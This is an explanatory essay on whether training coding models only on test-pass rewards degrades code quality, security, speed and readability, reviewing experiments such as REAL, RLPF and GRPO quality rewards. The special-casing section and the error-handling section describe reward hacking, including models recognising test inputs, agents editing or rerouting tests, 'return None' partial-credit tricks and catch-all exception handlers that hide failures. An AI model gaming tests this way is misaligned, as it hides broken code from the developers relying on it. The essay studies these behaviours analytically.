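An agent that works on one project for hours has to read its own earlier code. If that code is full of duplicated logic, a later change may miss one of the copies and fail a test, so bad structure would lower the agent's reward. SlopCodeBench shows that agents' code tends to get worse as they extend it. Training can correct this only if an episode is long enough for the agent to return to its earlier code and lose reward because of the bad structure.

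Many training episodes give the model little or no need to build on its own code. In the work by Li and colleagues, the model gives one answer, limited by default to about 8,000 tokens, and then the tests run. Repository tasks of the kind the Qwen Team describes take longer, but the model repairs a single fault in a project that other people wrote, and nobody has to extend the fix after the tests have run. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) limits each agent episode to 30 tool calls and 30 minutes. That agent judges code and doesn't write it, so the comparison is loose, but 30 tool calls would leave little time to build something and then run into problems with its design.

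On long tasks, Composer 2 writes summaries of its own progress and continues from them, and Cursor applies the final reward to every token in the chain. Such an agent may return to files that are no longer in its context, and clear names and small functions should then help it as they would help a colleague. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) trains a model to write fast low-level routines and splits long attempts into segments wherever the context is condensed. It measures how compilation, correctness and speed improve or regress over each segment. Working but tangled code would not lower these scores until a later segment, when the model struggles to change it.

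Even with a single reward at the end of a long task, training could pick up a modest benefit from good structure. Suppose half of all attempts start with a clean design and half with a messy one, and about half of all attempts pass. If the clean design raised the pass rate by five points, the difference would stand out from chance after roughly 1,600 attempts. *Beyond the Verdict* uses 2,048 attempts in each update. A one-point difference would take about 40,000 attempts, or 20 such updates. A more serious problem than the faint signal is that current episodes may not let bad structure lower the pass rate at all.

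### Limits on length and time

Length penalties and context limits could discourage bloated code, which takes more tokens, but developers mostly aim them at the reasoning that comes before the code. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* applies its length discount to reasoning tokens and exempts the final answer. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about half a point to one point, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

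The pressure to keep answers short is often intermittent as well. In *Beyond the Verdict* the length penalty was active for only three stretches of 20 training steps, which the researchers chose by watching for the reward to level off. Context limits could also penalize long answers if every answer that ran out of space counted as a failure, but some developers exempt such answers. Li and colleagues gave a random portion of these cut-off answers an advantage of zero, and the larger that portion was, the faster answers got longer. The starting model matters too. With the same kind of training, answers from Qwen 3 models got longer, while those from the older Qwen 2.5 models stayed level or got shorter.

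Time limits reject programs that run too slowly, but they don't distinguish between programs that finish within the limit. Chambon and colleagues point out that a correctness-only reward may include performance tests and still contain no information about how fast a passing program ran.

Even when limits shorten code, they may not make it simpler. Kadam cites a study in which language models tended to write code that was "shorter yet more complicated" than the reference solutions.

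### Other training in the mix

Few developers use test rewards alone, and the rest of the training can preserve a model's coding style. Earlier training sets the style that the other forces preserve. *ExecuCritic* (2026), for example, fine-tunes its model until it reliably writes code that compiles, then uses that version as the reference model. Its reward includes a trained critic's rating, and it keeps a small KL penalty to stop the model from drifting into degenerate styles that the critic overrates.

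Developers can also add protection during reinforcement learning. Each update in *SWE-growth* includes examples on which the model earns no reward and is only penalized for departing from its fine-tuned version. This partly answers the objection from Luo and colleagues, since a penalty on the current tasks does little to constrain behaviour elsewhere.

Mixing in earlier data is an older remedy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses it in a simple model with one old behaviour and one new one. Fine-tuning on new data alone drives the share of the old behaviour to zero. If a fifth of the data shows the old behaviour, its share ends up at exactly a fifth. Real networks follow the data less exactly, but the result also shows the remedy's weakness, since mixing preserves whatever the data contains, including careless code.

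Fine-tuning after reinforcement learning could change a model's coding style more than the test reward did, for better or worse. Released models are therefore poor evidence of the test reward's effects, because nobody outside the company that trained them can tell which stage produced a given habit.

### Special-casing and other false passes

The crudest way for a program to pass without solving the task is to recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. Hidden tests make this difficult for a model that only writes a function, although the task description may include examples that reappear in the tests. An agent working in a repository may also be able to find the tests, edit them or change how they run.

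Partial credit rewards cruder tricks. Two of the five tests for the second-largest number expect `None`, so a function that consists only of `return None` passes both. It earns nothing under an all-or-nothing reward but 0.4 under a reward for the share of tests passed, while an honest attempt that fails four of the five tests earns only 0.2. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* uses a reward of this kind, giving full marks for passing every test and otherwise the share passed among the first ten.

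Researchers repeatedly measured how often models deliberately exploit tests in 2025 and 2026, but the rates are not comparable enough to average. They depend on whether the model can see or change the tests and whether the task has an honest solution. A high rate on impossible tasks shows that a model will cheat when it has no other way to pass, but we can't infer from it how often the model cheats in ordinary work or how often cheating earned reward during its training.

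False passes also happen without any trick. *Code-R1* (ganler, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on test results with no fine-tuning first, and found that unreliable rewards interfered with its training. The causes included wrong tests, tasks that depended on missing images, and differences between the computer that ran the code and the one the task assumed. Only about 10,000 of 26,000 tasks from one dataset remained after validation. Better tests and a better sandbox can fix many of these problems, so they are flaws in carelessly built test rewards more than in test rewards in general.

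### Error handling that hides failures

Catch-all exception handlers are the habit that critics mention most, and a test reward can favour them directly. This version of the second-largest-number function makes no attempt to check whether the list is long enough:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    try:
        return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
    except Exception:
        return None
```

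It passes all five tests. Without the handler it would crash on `[7]` and on the empty list, so the handler raises an all-or-nothing reward from 0 to 1. But the handler also catches unintended errors. Given `[3, None, 2]`, the function returns `None`, as if the list had no second-largest value, while both earlier versions would have stopped with an error. A handler for index errors alone would pass the same five tests and still expose the corrupt list. The reward therefore favours having a handler, but not keeping it narrow. When a model cannot predict which error will occur, the catch-all version is more likely to pass.

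This mechanism fits a complaint that Karpathy (2025) posted in October. He wrote that he didn't know what labs were doing to models during reinforcement learning, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", even unlikely ones, and he jokingly called for improved rewards. Thousands of people liked the post, so many evidently recognised the problem, and one reply described models that insert fake values so that a function can never fail. The post is an experienced programmer's observation rather than a measurement, and his suggestion that reinforcement learning is responsible is a guess.

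Karpathy's own account also points to another cause. In the interview excerpted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he said the models kept trying to turn his project into a production code base. Production software has to survive bad input and lost connections, so a model could have learned the habit by imitating such software and then applied it where it wasn't needed. Counting the catch-all handlers a model writes for the same tasks before and after test-only training would help separate the two explanations.

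### Copying code instead of changing it

Suppose twenty parts of a project use the same function for reading dates, and a task requires one of them to accept a new date format. A good programmer would usually extend the shared function. But a mistake there could break any of the other nineteen, and the project's existing tests might catch it. Copying the function under a new name and changing only the copy avoids that risk. If copying passes the tests slightly more often as a result, training reinforces it on average.

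Better tests may make this worse. When a project's tests cover the nineteen other parts more thoroughly, a careless edit to the shared function is more likely to fail, so copying the function becomes more attractive. The exception is a test that requires the new format to work everywhere, because the copy would fail it.

Kadam cites an analysis by the company GitClear, which found that the share of copied and pasted code rose over time while the share of moved or reorganised code fell. He treats the analysis as industry data that is less reliable than research. Training AI tools on pass-or-fail test rewards would produce this trend, but so would programmers accepting more suggestions from those tools and spending less time reorganising the result, regardless of how the tools were trained.

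## Training experiments with test rewards alone

Training experiments can show what a test reward does to a model better than trends in real projects can, because a trend such as the rise in copied code has too many possible causes. Researchers train copies of one model with different rewards, keep everything else fixed, and score all the copies on the same tasks. If the copy trained on tests alone writes worse code than the starting model, and a copy trained with another reward does not, the test reward is the likely cause.

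Few studies examine how training with test rewards alone affects code quality. Kadam counts 124 studies that try to improve the quality of models' code through training, and only 15 of them measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted. In the experiments below, the test-only run is usually a control, included for comparison with another reward that the researchers wanted to promote.

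### REAL: one model, three rewards

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced REAL, a method that rewards a model for passing tests and for satisfying a static analyser. To find out what each reward contributed, they also trained with each one alone. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an open coding model, at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

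They used three sets of Python tasks with short solutions, averaging 128 to 203 tokens:

- APPS+ has algorithm problems, 2,038 for training and 519 for testing.
- SafeSQL has 339 training and 85 test tasks in which the program must query a database.
- SecCodePLT+ has 655 training and 164 test tasks that invite various known security weaknesses.

The test reward was the share of tests passed, or −1 if the program would not run, so it wasn't strictly pass-or-fail. The analyser reward was 1 if a checker found no defects and 0 otherwise. The checker for APPS+ was MyPy, which looks for missing or inconsistent data types in Python code. The researchers built a detector for the other two sets that traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation. The combined reward was a weighted average of the test and analyser rewards.

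The table shows the percentage of test tasks on which the program passed every test and the percentage on which the checker found no defects.

| Size and reward | APPS+: tests | APPS+: MyPy | SafeSQL: tests | SafeSQL: security | SecCodePLT+: tests | SecCodePLT+: security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 19.7 | 21.8 | 41.2 | 54.1 | 12.8 | 36.0 |
| 0.5B, tests only | 25.0 | 17.3 | 77.6 | 4.7 | 73.2 | 14.0 |
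| 0.5B, analyser only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 35.3 | 100 | 7.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.5B, both | 30.6 | 95.6 | 76.5 | 89.4 | 58.5 | 79.9 |
| 3B, before training | 49.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 | 45.9 | 28.0 | 33.5 |
| 3B, tests only | 56.1 | 14.6 | 85.9 | 8.2 | 76.8 | 28.0 |
| 3B, analyser only | 46.6 | 93.8 | 55.3 | 100 | 15.9 | 90.2 |
| 3B, both | 55.5 | 92.7 | 84.7 | 100 | 73.8 | 84.8 |
| 7B, before training | 59.0 | 15.8 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 29.9 | 39.0 |
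| 7B, tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 87.1 | 5.9 | 78.0 | 34.8 |
| 7B, analyser only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 63.5 | 100 | 34.1 | 83.5 |
| 7B, both | 66.7 | 92.3 | 85.9 | 100 | 75.6 | 82.9 |

### Maintainability barely moved

Yao and colleagues treat a program as maintainable if it passes MyPy. By that measure, training on test rewards alone made little difference to the larger models. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model's code passed MyPy on three more of the 519 tasks than before, and the 7-billion-parameter model's code passed on four fewer. Chance could easily produce changes this small. The smallest model's code passed on 90 tasks, down from 113, a drop of borderline statistical significance for a test set of this size.

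Programs that passed every test are the ones a programmer might keep. The next table, calculated from the published rates, shows how many of them also satisfied the checker before and after test-only training.

| Size | APPS+ | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26 of 102 (25%) → 39 of 130 (30%) | 6 of 21 (29%) → 14 of 120 (12%) | 17 of 35 (49%) → 2 of 66 (3%) |
| 3B | 51 of 259 (20%) → 59 of 291 (20%) | 18 of 46 (39%) → 34 of 126 (27%) | 23 of 51 (45%) → 5 of 73 (7%) |
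| 7B | 56 of 306 (18%) → 63 of 346 (18%) | 18 of 49 (37%) → 47 of 128 (37%) | 50 of 55 (91%) → 3 of 74 (4%) |

On APPS+, programs that passed their tests did not get worse for any of the three models. The smallest model's decline occurred entirely among programs that failed their tests, where the share passing MyPy fell from 21% to 13%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the shares for APPS+ and SecCodePLT+ hardly changed, even though it solved 79 more SecCodePLT+ tasks than before.

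This is what the KL result predicts for a trait that the reward ignores. The match may be partly luck, because the model solved different tasks before and after training, and because the paper mentions PPO's clipping but no KL penalty when it describes the training method. Still, the APPS+ column doesn't support the claim that maintainability declines whenever nothing rewards it.

But MyPy measures only a small part of maintainability. In the paper's example, a function that converts temperatures, MyPy reports a missing type annotation (a label for the kind of value a function takes or returns) and two calculations that mix text with numbers. Type annotations help a reader, but neither version of the second-largest-number function has any, so a checker that requires them would reject both the clean version and the messy one. MyPy also doesn't check for unclear names, deep nesting or useless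 flags, so a model could have started writing much more tangled code without changing these figures.

Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's code already failed MyPy on 84% of the tasks. Its makers had trained it to imitate a lot of existing code, and much Python code has no annotations. The critics' premise that earlier training favoured good code is mostly false for this property, so the test reward could not make it much worse.

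### Why database safety collapsed

In the SafeSQL results, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 75 safe programs out of 85 before test-only training and 5 of 85 afterward, while its test pass rate rose from 65% to 87%.

The weakness is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a user typed, an attacker can type SQL and have the database run it. The usual protection is to write the command with placeholders and send the user's values separately, so that the database treats them as data. Both methods return the same rows for ordinary input, so an ordinary test doesn't detect the difference.

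On that description, safety should have stayed roughly stable without a reward, as type annotations did. Part of the difference is that MyPy scores started low, while the 7-billion-parameter model had far more database safety to lose. But starting levels don't explain the whole difference, because the smallest model started fairly low on SecCodePLT+, at 36%, and still fell to 14%.

Something in the training seems to have favoured the unsafe method. Before training, the three models wrote safe queries on 54%, 46% and 88% of the tasks, and all ended between 5% and 8%. Random drift would probably have left their final rates more spread out. The tendency of common answers to gain on rare ones doesn't explain the collapse either, because it should have made safe queries even more common in the largest model, which started at 88%.

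Yao and colleagues note the decline without explaining it. One possible cause is the −1 for programs that don't run. A command with placeholders fails if it receives the wrong number of values, which is an easy mistake to make when some search conditions are optional. Pasting text into the command avoids that error. Converting a user's input to a number is also safer, but it raises an error if the input isn't a number. If safe programs crashed slightly more often during training, they received lower rewards on average, even though no test checked safety. Type annotations don't carry this risk, because Python doesn't enforce them when it runs a program.

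The narrow task set could have made the effect larger. All 339 SafeSQL training tasks require much the same kind of program, so a small advantage for one way of building queries would apply to nearly all of them. APPS+ covers many kinds of problem, so no single way of writing code would help with all of them.

The detector may also exaggerate the drop. Its designers prioritised catching every weakness over avoiding false alarms, and it recognises protective steps by rules of thumb, so some of the flagged programs could be safe but written in an unfamiliar way. This seems unlikely to account for a drop from 75 programs to 5, but nobody appears to have checked the flagged programs by hand.

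In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues replaced the detector in the combined reward with unit tests for security flaws, so that the whole reward came from running tests. On SafeSQL, 82% to 89% of the resulting programs satisfied the detector, compared with 5% to 8% when the tests covered only function. The collapse therefore came from what the tests covered, not from the use of tests. The safety tests helped less on SecCodePLT+, where only 34% to 47% of programs satisfied the detector, compared with 80% or more after training with the detector itself.

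This result is the best evidence in REAL that training on test rewards alone can make code worse. However, it concerns security, and the likely cause is that the reward penalised the better code. Critics usually describe a more gradual decline, in which code becomes less readable because nothing rewards readability.

### Imitation and the combined reward

Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on correct solutions that satisfied the checker. On APPS+, this raised the share of programs that passed MyPy to 74.8%, 81.9% and 86.9% for the three sizes. Asking the untrained models to write maintainable code had little effect, with shares of 18.9%, 19.5% and 23.1%.

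Models trained by imitation clearly pick up whatever style their examples have. But the examples here were chosen for the same property that the researchers measured, so the result is weak evidence about imitating ordinary code. On APPS+, fine-tuning on these examples lowered the test pass rates of the two larger models by 4 and 6 percentage points. On SecCodePLT+, imitation raised test pass rates to between 87% and 89%, higher than test-only training achieved.

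The combined reward did better on APPS+. MyPy pass rates rose to between 92% and 96%, and the 7-billion-parameter model passed the tests on 66.7% of the tasks, the same share as after test-only training. Programs that met both criteria made up 62.0% of the total, compared with 46.6% after imitation and 12.1% after training on tests alone. The smallest model solved more problems with the combined reward than with tests only.

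This comparison strongly supports the first of the three claims. Two copies of one model solved the same number of problems but differed enormously in a property that the test reward left out. Rewarding one copy for that property as well did not reduce its correctness. On SecCodePLT+, however, the combined reward lowered test pass rates, most of all for the smallest model, which passed 58.5% with the combined reward and 73.2% with tests alone.

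A reward based only on an analyser isn't enough to train a model to write working code. In early trials with such a reward, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no defects. In the main experiment, the smallest model's code passed MyPy on 99.8% of the APPS+ tasks but solved only 4.4% of them.

Kadam points out that the researchers evaluated REAL with the same detectors that supplied its reward. A model that has learned to pass MyPy's checks will score well on MyPy, and someone would have to read the code to find out whether it had improved in other ways. This objection applies much less to the test-only runs, because the detectors played no part in those models' rewards.

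### Test-only controls in studies of speed

Studies that reward execution speed also include test-only runs for comparison. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on performance-sensitive tasks in six programming languages. Each task came with a plain baseline program and a faster one written by an expert. The researchers rewarded one copy of the model only for correct programs. They rewarded another copy more for faster correct programs, and gave it a little credit for failed programs that at least compiled or ran.

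| | Tasks solved, of 306 | Solutions no faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34 | 9 (26%) |
| Correctness reward only | 153 | 56 (37%) |
| Correctness and speed | 167 | 25 (15%) |

The rise from 26% to 37% is weak evidence of quality drift, in which correct programs become slower under a reward that ignores speed. The first group had only 34 programs, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The trained model also solved more than four times as many tasks, presumably including harder ones on which beating the baseline takes more skill. The number of tasks with a correct program faster than the baseline rose from 25 to 97, so by that count the correctness reward helped with speed.

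A fair comparison would use only tasks that the model solved both before and after training. Jing and colleagues did this on a second benchmark, EffiBench-X, where the speed-rewarded model's programs ran 3.9% faster on average than the original model's. Their results table omits the copy trained only for correctness, so it can't show whether a test reward slows code down. All the runs used a single random seed.

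The evidence for a difference between the two rewards is much stronger. The trained copies solved similar numbers of tasks, but 37% of the solutions from the copy rewarded only for correctness failed to beat the baseline, compared with 15% from the copy trained with the other reward.

Chambon and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller model than the one described earlier. After correctness-only training, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 43.5% of contest problems, and 18.0% of its attempts were both correct and in the faster half of human submissions, so about 41% of its correct programs reached the faster half. A model that matched the speed of correct human programs would score about 50%, so this one was only somewhat slower. Adding more thorough tests, including some that take a long time to run, raised the share only to 44%. Their best speed reward raised it to about two-thirds.

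Afterburner, an earlier method, rewarded both correctness and speed. It made code more efficient overall, yet the share of solutions slower than every human submission rose from 0.33% to 7.33%. A property that gets worse in some programs during training therefore does not prove that the reward left it out.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports a similar contrast for an agent's ability to check its own work. The researchers trained copies of one fine-tuned model with matched tasks and numbers of updates. The agent's checks had a precision of 28.5% with a correctness-only reward and 38.4% when the reward also covered checking. The share of tasks solved was also slightly higher with the second reward, at 40.7% compared with 39.6%. Like the speed results, these figures compare two rewards, so they show that the skill responds to reward but not whether correctness-only training had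 reduced it.

### Readability has no such experiment

Researchers have measured speed and type errors, probably because both are easy to measure. No published run seems to have tracked readability or cyclomatic complexity across checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) while tests were the only reward. Kadam's own reinforcement-learning experiment combined test and analyser rewards, so it can't isolate the effect of test rewards. He also found no study that measured how length bias or test exploitation affects code quality.

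In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion models, which write a program by filling in masked text over several steps instead of from left to right. They varied only the reward, with one version rewarding the share of tests passed and another rewarding the program's Pylint score. This would be a good design for studying quality drift, but the researchers wanted to know which reward produced more correct programs, so they mainly compared accuracy.

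Unexpectedly, one of the models, DiffuCoder, solved 67.1% of HumanEval with the Pylint reward, compared with 53.9% with the test reward. It also did slightly better on two other benchmarks. The models passed so few tests early in training that the test reward was almost always near zero and they learned little from it, while Pylint gave a graded score to every program. Pylint also reports undefined names and other outright errors, and avoiding those makes a program more likely to work regardless of its style. These differences are at least as likely to explain the result as the possibility that clean code is easier to get right.

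The missing experiment would need only existing methods. A developer who has the checkpoints from a training run rewarded only by tests could give each checkpoint the same tasks, keep the programs that pass, and ask programmers to compare their quality without knowing which checkpoint produced each one.

### Drift in a model's written reasoning

Researchers have more closely studied the readability of the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which is also unrewarded. The best-known early case of poor readability is R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that bilingual people also mix languages, so the mixing may not be a sign of decay.

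Sullivan and Koller use "language drift" for a model's departure from the way people write, and they measure it as an average KL divergence:

```
drift = average over prompts of KL(human language, model)
```

The two terms are in the reverse of their order in the KL penalty. This version becomes large when the model gives a very low probability to something people would plausibly write.

A model's drift from human language provably has no upper limit when the only reward is for the right final answer, but it does have one under fine-tuning. When the reward depends only on the answer, the text before it can change in any way that leaves the answer correct. Fine-tuning compares the model with a fixed body of text, and a model that keeps matching that text at least as well as before can drift only a limited distance from human language.

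The same argument applies to code if style replaces the reasoning text and behaviour replaces the answer. A test reward then sets no limit on how strange a passing program may look. But Sullivan and Koller say that this kind of training makes drift possible without necessarily causing it. In their proof, they count any series of models whose reward never falls as a training run, including series that no real algorithm would produce, and they leave out the KL penalty.

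A third theorem states that any limit on a model's drift from human language also limits the reward it can reach. This gives little reason to think that correct programs have to be ugly, because the paper's definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. A model that becomes nearly certain of the right answer drifts by this measure, since people would sometimes give other answers, but its reasoning could stay exactly as readable as before. The paper acknowledges that the result can come entirely from the answers, though it argues that readable reasoning with a changed relation to the answer is itself a form of drift.

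Their experiments are more useful. They trained three small models that had no instruction training (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B) on school mathematics problems in two ways: by reinforcement learning on the final answer, and by fine-tuning on worked solutions. They repeated every run with five random seeds. To measure readability, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and asked three other models to guess the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. The guesses should match more often when the reasoning is easier to follow.

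Llama and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Llama and Gemma had more to learn. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop writing once it had answered. Llama and Gemma had solved almost none and had to find new ways of working.

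The Llama and Gemma runs also diverged. Models trained from the same starting point with different seeds were worse at following each other's reasoning than the fine-tuned models were. This is consistent with the reward not constraining how the models write their reasoning. In SafeSQL, by contrast, models of three sizes all developed the same unsafe habit.

The comparison is between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on clearly written solutions, so some of the gap in readability could come from fine-tuning making reasoning clearer than it was at the start. Sullivan and Koller give examples of odd language from the trained models, such as a passage that confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. But the readability scores do not include the untrained models, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning making reasoning less readable.

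If the same explanation held for code, models would keep their style on tasks they could already do and lose it on tasks that required a new approach. REAL provides a rough test of this, with mixed results. The 7-billion-parameter model improved most on SecCodePLT+, from 30% to 78% of tasks solved, and the security of its passing programs did not change. On SafeSQL, the model had much less to learn, but security fell sharply.

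Code is also more constrained than written reasoning, because a program has to follow the grammar of its language to run and each name has to refer to the same thing throughout. The parts of a program most like written reasoning are its comments, which the computer ignores, and its choice of names, which the computer treats as arbitrary labels. If test-only training causes this kind of drift in code, it should appear in the comments and names first, and neither MyPy nor runtime measurements would detect it.

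## Adding code quality to the reward

If models write poor code because quality isn't rewarded, then rewarding quality should improve their code. REAL found narrow support for this prediction: its combined reward greatly raised the share of programs that satisfied MyPy. Other researchers and several companies have tried broader rewards, including scores that combine many analysers, reward models that learn from programmers' choices, and language models that grade code against a checklist. As with REAL, success would show that rewarding quality improves it, but wouldn't show that the test reward had lowered it.

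### Turning analyser warnings into a reward

REAL's all-or-nothing analyser reward gave a program with one small fault no more than a program with fifty. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a graded score instead. Their software runs existing tools such as Pylint, MyPy and the security checker Bandit, along with checks they wrote themselves for faults such as overly broad exception handlers. Each finding gets a weight according to its severity: 0.5 for a mere remark, 1 for low severity, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If the weights of a program's findings add up to W, its score is:

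```
quality = 1 / (1 + W)
```

A program with no findings scores 1, one low-severity finding brings the score down to 0.5, and one medium-severity finding brings it down to 0.29. The total reward is a weighted sum:

```
reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests + 0.5 × quality
```

The format term checks that the answer contains one properly marked block of code, and the tests term is the share of hidden tests passed. Kadam used a stricter rule in his own training runs. A program earned a reward only if it passed its tests and his analysers found no problems. The table compares both rules with a plain test reward, assuming every program has the right format.

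| Program | Tests only | Weighted sum | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests, no findings | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Passes all tests, one low-severity finding | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Passes all tests, one medium-severity finding | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Fails all tests, no findings | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, a program that fails every test but has no quality findings gets a higher reward than a working program with one medium-severity finding. A model that can write clean, working programs still gets the highest reward by writing them, but a weak model that rarely solves the task may gain more by cleaning up programs that fail. Rewarding only programs that are both working and clean avoids this, but a weak model then has little to learn from because few of its programs get any reward.

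The quality term also lets the model learn from tasks it can already solve. Suppose all eight programs in a GRPO group pass their tests. Under a test reward alone, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. If four of the programs have no findings and the other four have one low-severity finding each, the quality term makes their rewards 1.00 and 0.75. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the programs had failed their tests.

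GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would still be +1 and −1 if the two rewards differed by only 0.01. Even a small quality bonus therefore produces advantages of ordinary size when every program passes. But if a grader gives slightly different scores to eight equally good programs, GRPO turns that noise into advantages of ordinary size too. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so it would keep those advantages small.

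Every token in an answer shares one advantage, so an unused import that lowers the score also counts against the good lines. Kadam points out that secure and insecure programs often differ in only a few tokens, so some security methods aim the training signal at those tokens. This can't be done for a muddled design, because it has no single faulty token.

### Small models improved, and people noticed

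Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 Python problems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the problems because those in the usual benchmarks were too simple to reveal many differences in quality. For comparison, they also trained each model with GRPO without the quality term.

| Model | Quality score, without → with quality reward | Tests passed, without → with quality reward |
|---|---|---|
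| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

All three models improved on the score used as their reward, as one would expect. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness did not suffer, but OLMo's test score fell by almost nine points. OLMo was also the weakest of the three, so it had the most to gain from writing tidy programs that failed, though one result can't show that it did so.

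The human check is more informative. Expert annotators compared pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, unlabeled and in random order, and judged the quality-rewarded model's solution to be of higher quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. In one published example, the other model's solution imports a module it never uses and handles an index error that cannot occur. The quality-rewarded model's solution does neither and adds type annotations.

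This supports the prediction better than any analyser score could, since people who knew nothing about the reward preferred the code it produced. However, the annotators judged only Qwen's code, and the quality-rewarded Qwen also had a test pass rate 12 percentage points higher. They may have preferred its code partly because it looked more likely to work. Comparing only pairs in which both solutions passed would have separated the effect of quality from that of correctness.

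### Larger models gained less on independent measures

Kadam trained two much larger Gemma 4 models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, using the rule that requires both passing tests and a clean analyser report. He then compared them with the original models under the same conditions: each model made four attempts per task, and his warning-based ranker chose among those that passed the visible tests.

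The two trained models' code had 6.3 and 6.7 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than the originals' code, a reduction of about a third. But the trained models differed little from the originals on measures outside the reward. For both models, the changes in nesting-weighted complexity and two test-based measures of security were within the margin of error, and a language-model judge rated only one of the two more highly than its original. Human raters scored the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

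Kadam set a harder comparison than Robeyns and Aitchison did, because he selected the cleanest attempt from each untrained model. He didn't train a copy on tests alone, so his experiment can't show how much quality the analyser reward would recover if a test reward had damaged it. It does suggest that a developer can get much of the benefit of an analyser reward by sampling several programs and choosing the cleanest.

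Other training methods came out similarly. Kadam retrained the 31-billion-parameter Gemma with ten published methods, most of them aimed at security or speed. Seven improved every measure of the quality they targeted compared with a single attempt by the original model. When the original could choose the better of two attempts, only three did. (These counts compare averages and ignore the margin of error.)

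### Reward models with a readability criterion

A reward model could learn from examples to recognise faults that analysers miss, such as a misleading name. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, observe that developers have largely avoided reward models for code and relied on running the code instead. Earlier datasets for evaluating such models on code contained only pairs of Python solutions, one working and one with a bug, so a reward model could do well on them without being able to judge readability.

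Their own dataset has more than 350,000 pairs and covers five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability as a single criterion. Many pairs come from GitHub commits, which are recorded changes to a project's files. When a project accepts a change to a single file, the versions before and after form a pair, and the acceptance suggests the later version is better.

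A reward model reads the task, the program and the criteria, and produces one number. Developers usually train such models by treating the difference between two scores as a prediction of which program people would choose:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score_B − score_A))
```

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people would choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. In reinforcement learning, the developer could add a program's score to its test reward, or use the score alone where the code can't run. The second option matters because most real code depends on other files, and fragments in languages such as Rust and Go often can't compile by themselves. Themis users can also select the criteria, so the same reward model can grade readability alone or all five qualities together.

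Paul and colleagues tested more than 50 reward models on about 8,900 pairs in eight languages and found them of limited use for judging anything except correctness. They list this benchmark, the training data and the new reward models as contributions, but not a coding model trained on the scores. Ranking programs that people have already written is easier than guiding training, because training pushes a model toward whatever scores highest, including programs unlike any in the data. The commit data may also be misleading, since a project can accept a change that makes a file less readable if the change fixes something important.

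Few researchers have tried the whole procedure. Of the studies Kadam reviewed, 16 used a static analyser to train for readability or maintainability, and five used a learned reward model.

### How a rubric grader scores a patch

The criteria that a rubric grader applies can refer to the particular project. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had a language model explore a repository and write a checklist for each task before it saw any solution. The criteria cover four areas: whether the edit is small and in the right place, whether it meets the request, whether it avoids cheating and needless disruption, and whether it should run properly. Each criterion has a weight w from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). A second model then reads a patch and gives each criterion a score s of 0 or 1:

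```
rubric score = sum of (w × s) / sum of w
```

In the earlier example, twenty parts of a project share a function for reading dates, and one part has to accept a new format. A rubric might require the patch to accept the new format (weight 3), extend the shared function instead of copying it (2), leave unrelated code alone (2) and use clear names (1). Both a patch that copies the function and one that extends it might pass the tests, but the first scores at most 6/8, or 0.75, while the second scores 1 if it meets all four criteria.

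Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics to choose among 16 attempts at each of 500 problems from real software projects. When Qwen3-Coder-30B made the attempts, choosing at random solved 39.6% of the problems and choosing by rubric solved 54.2%. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 65.6%. Graders can therefore use the rubrics to identify correct patches fairly well without running them. Writing a rubric costs only about 25 cents, and grading a patch costs about a third of a cent.

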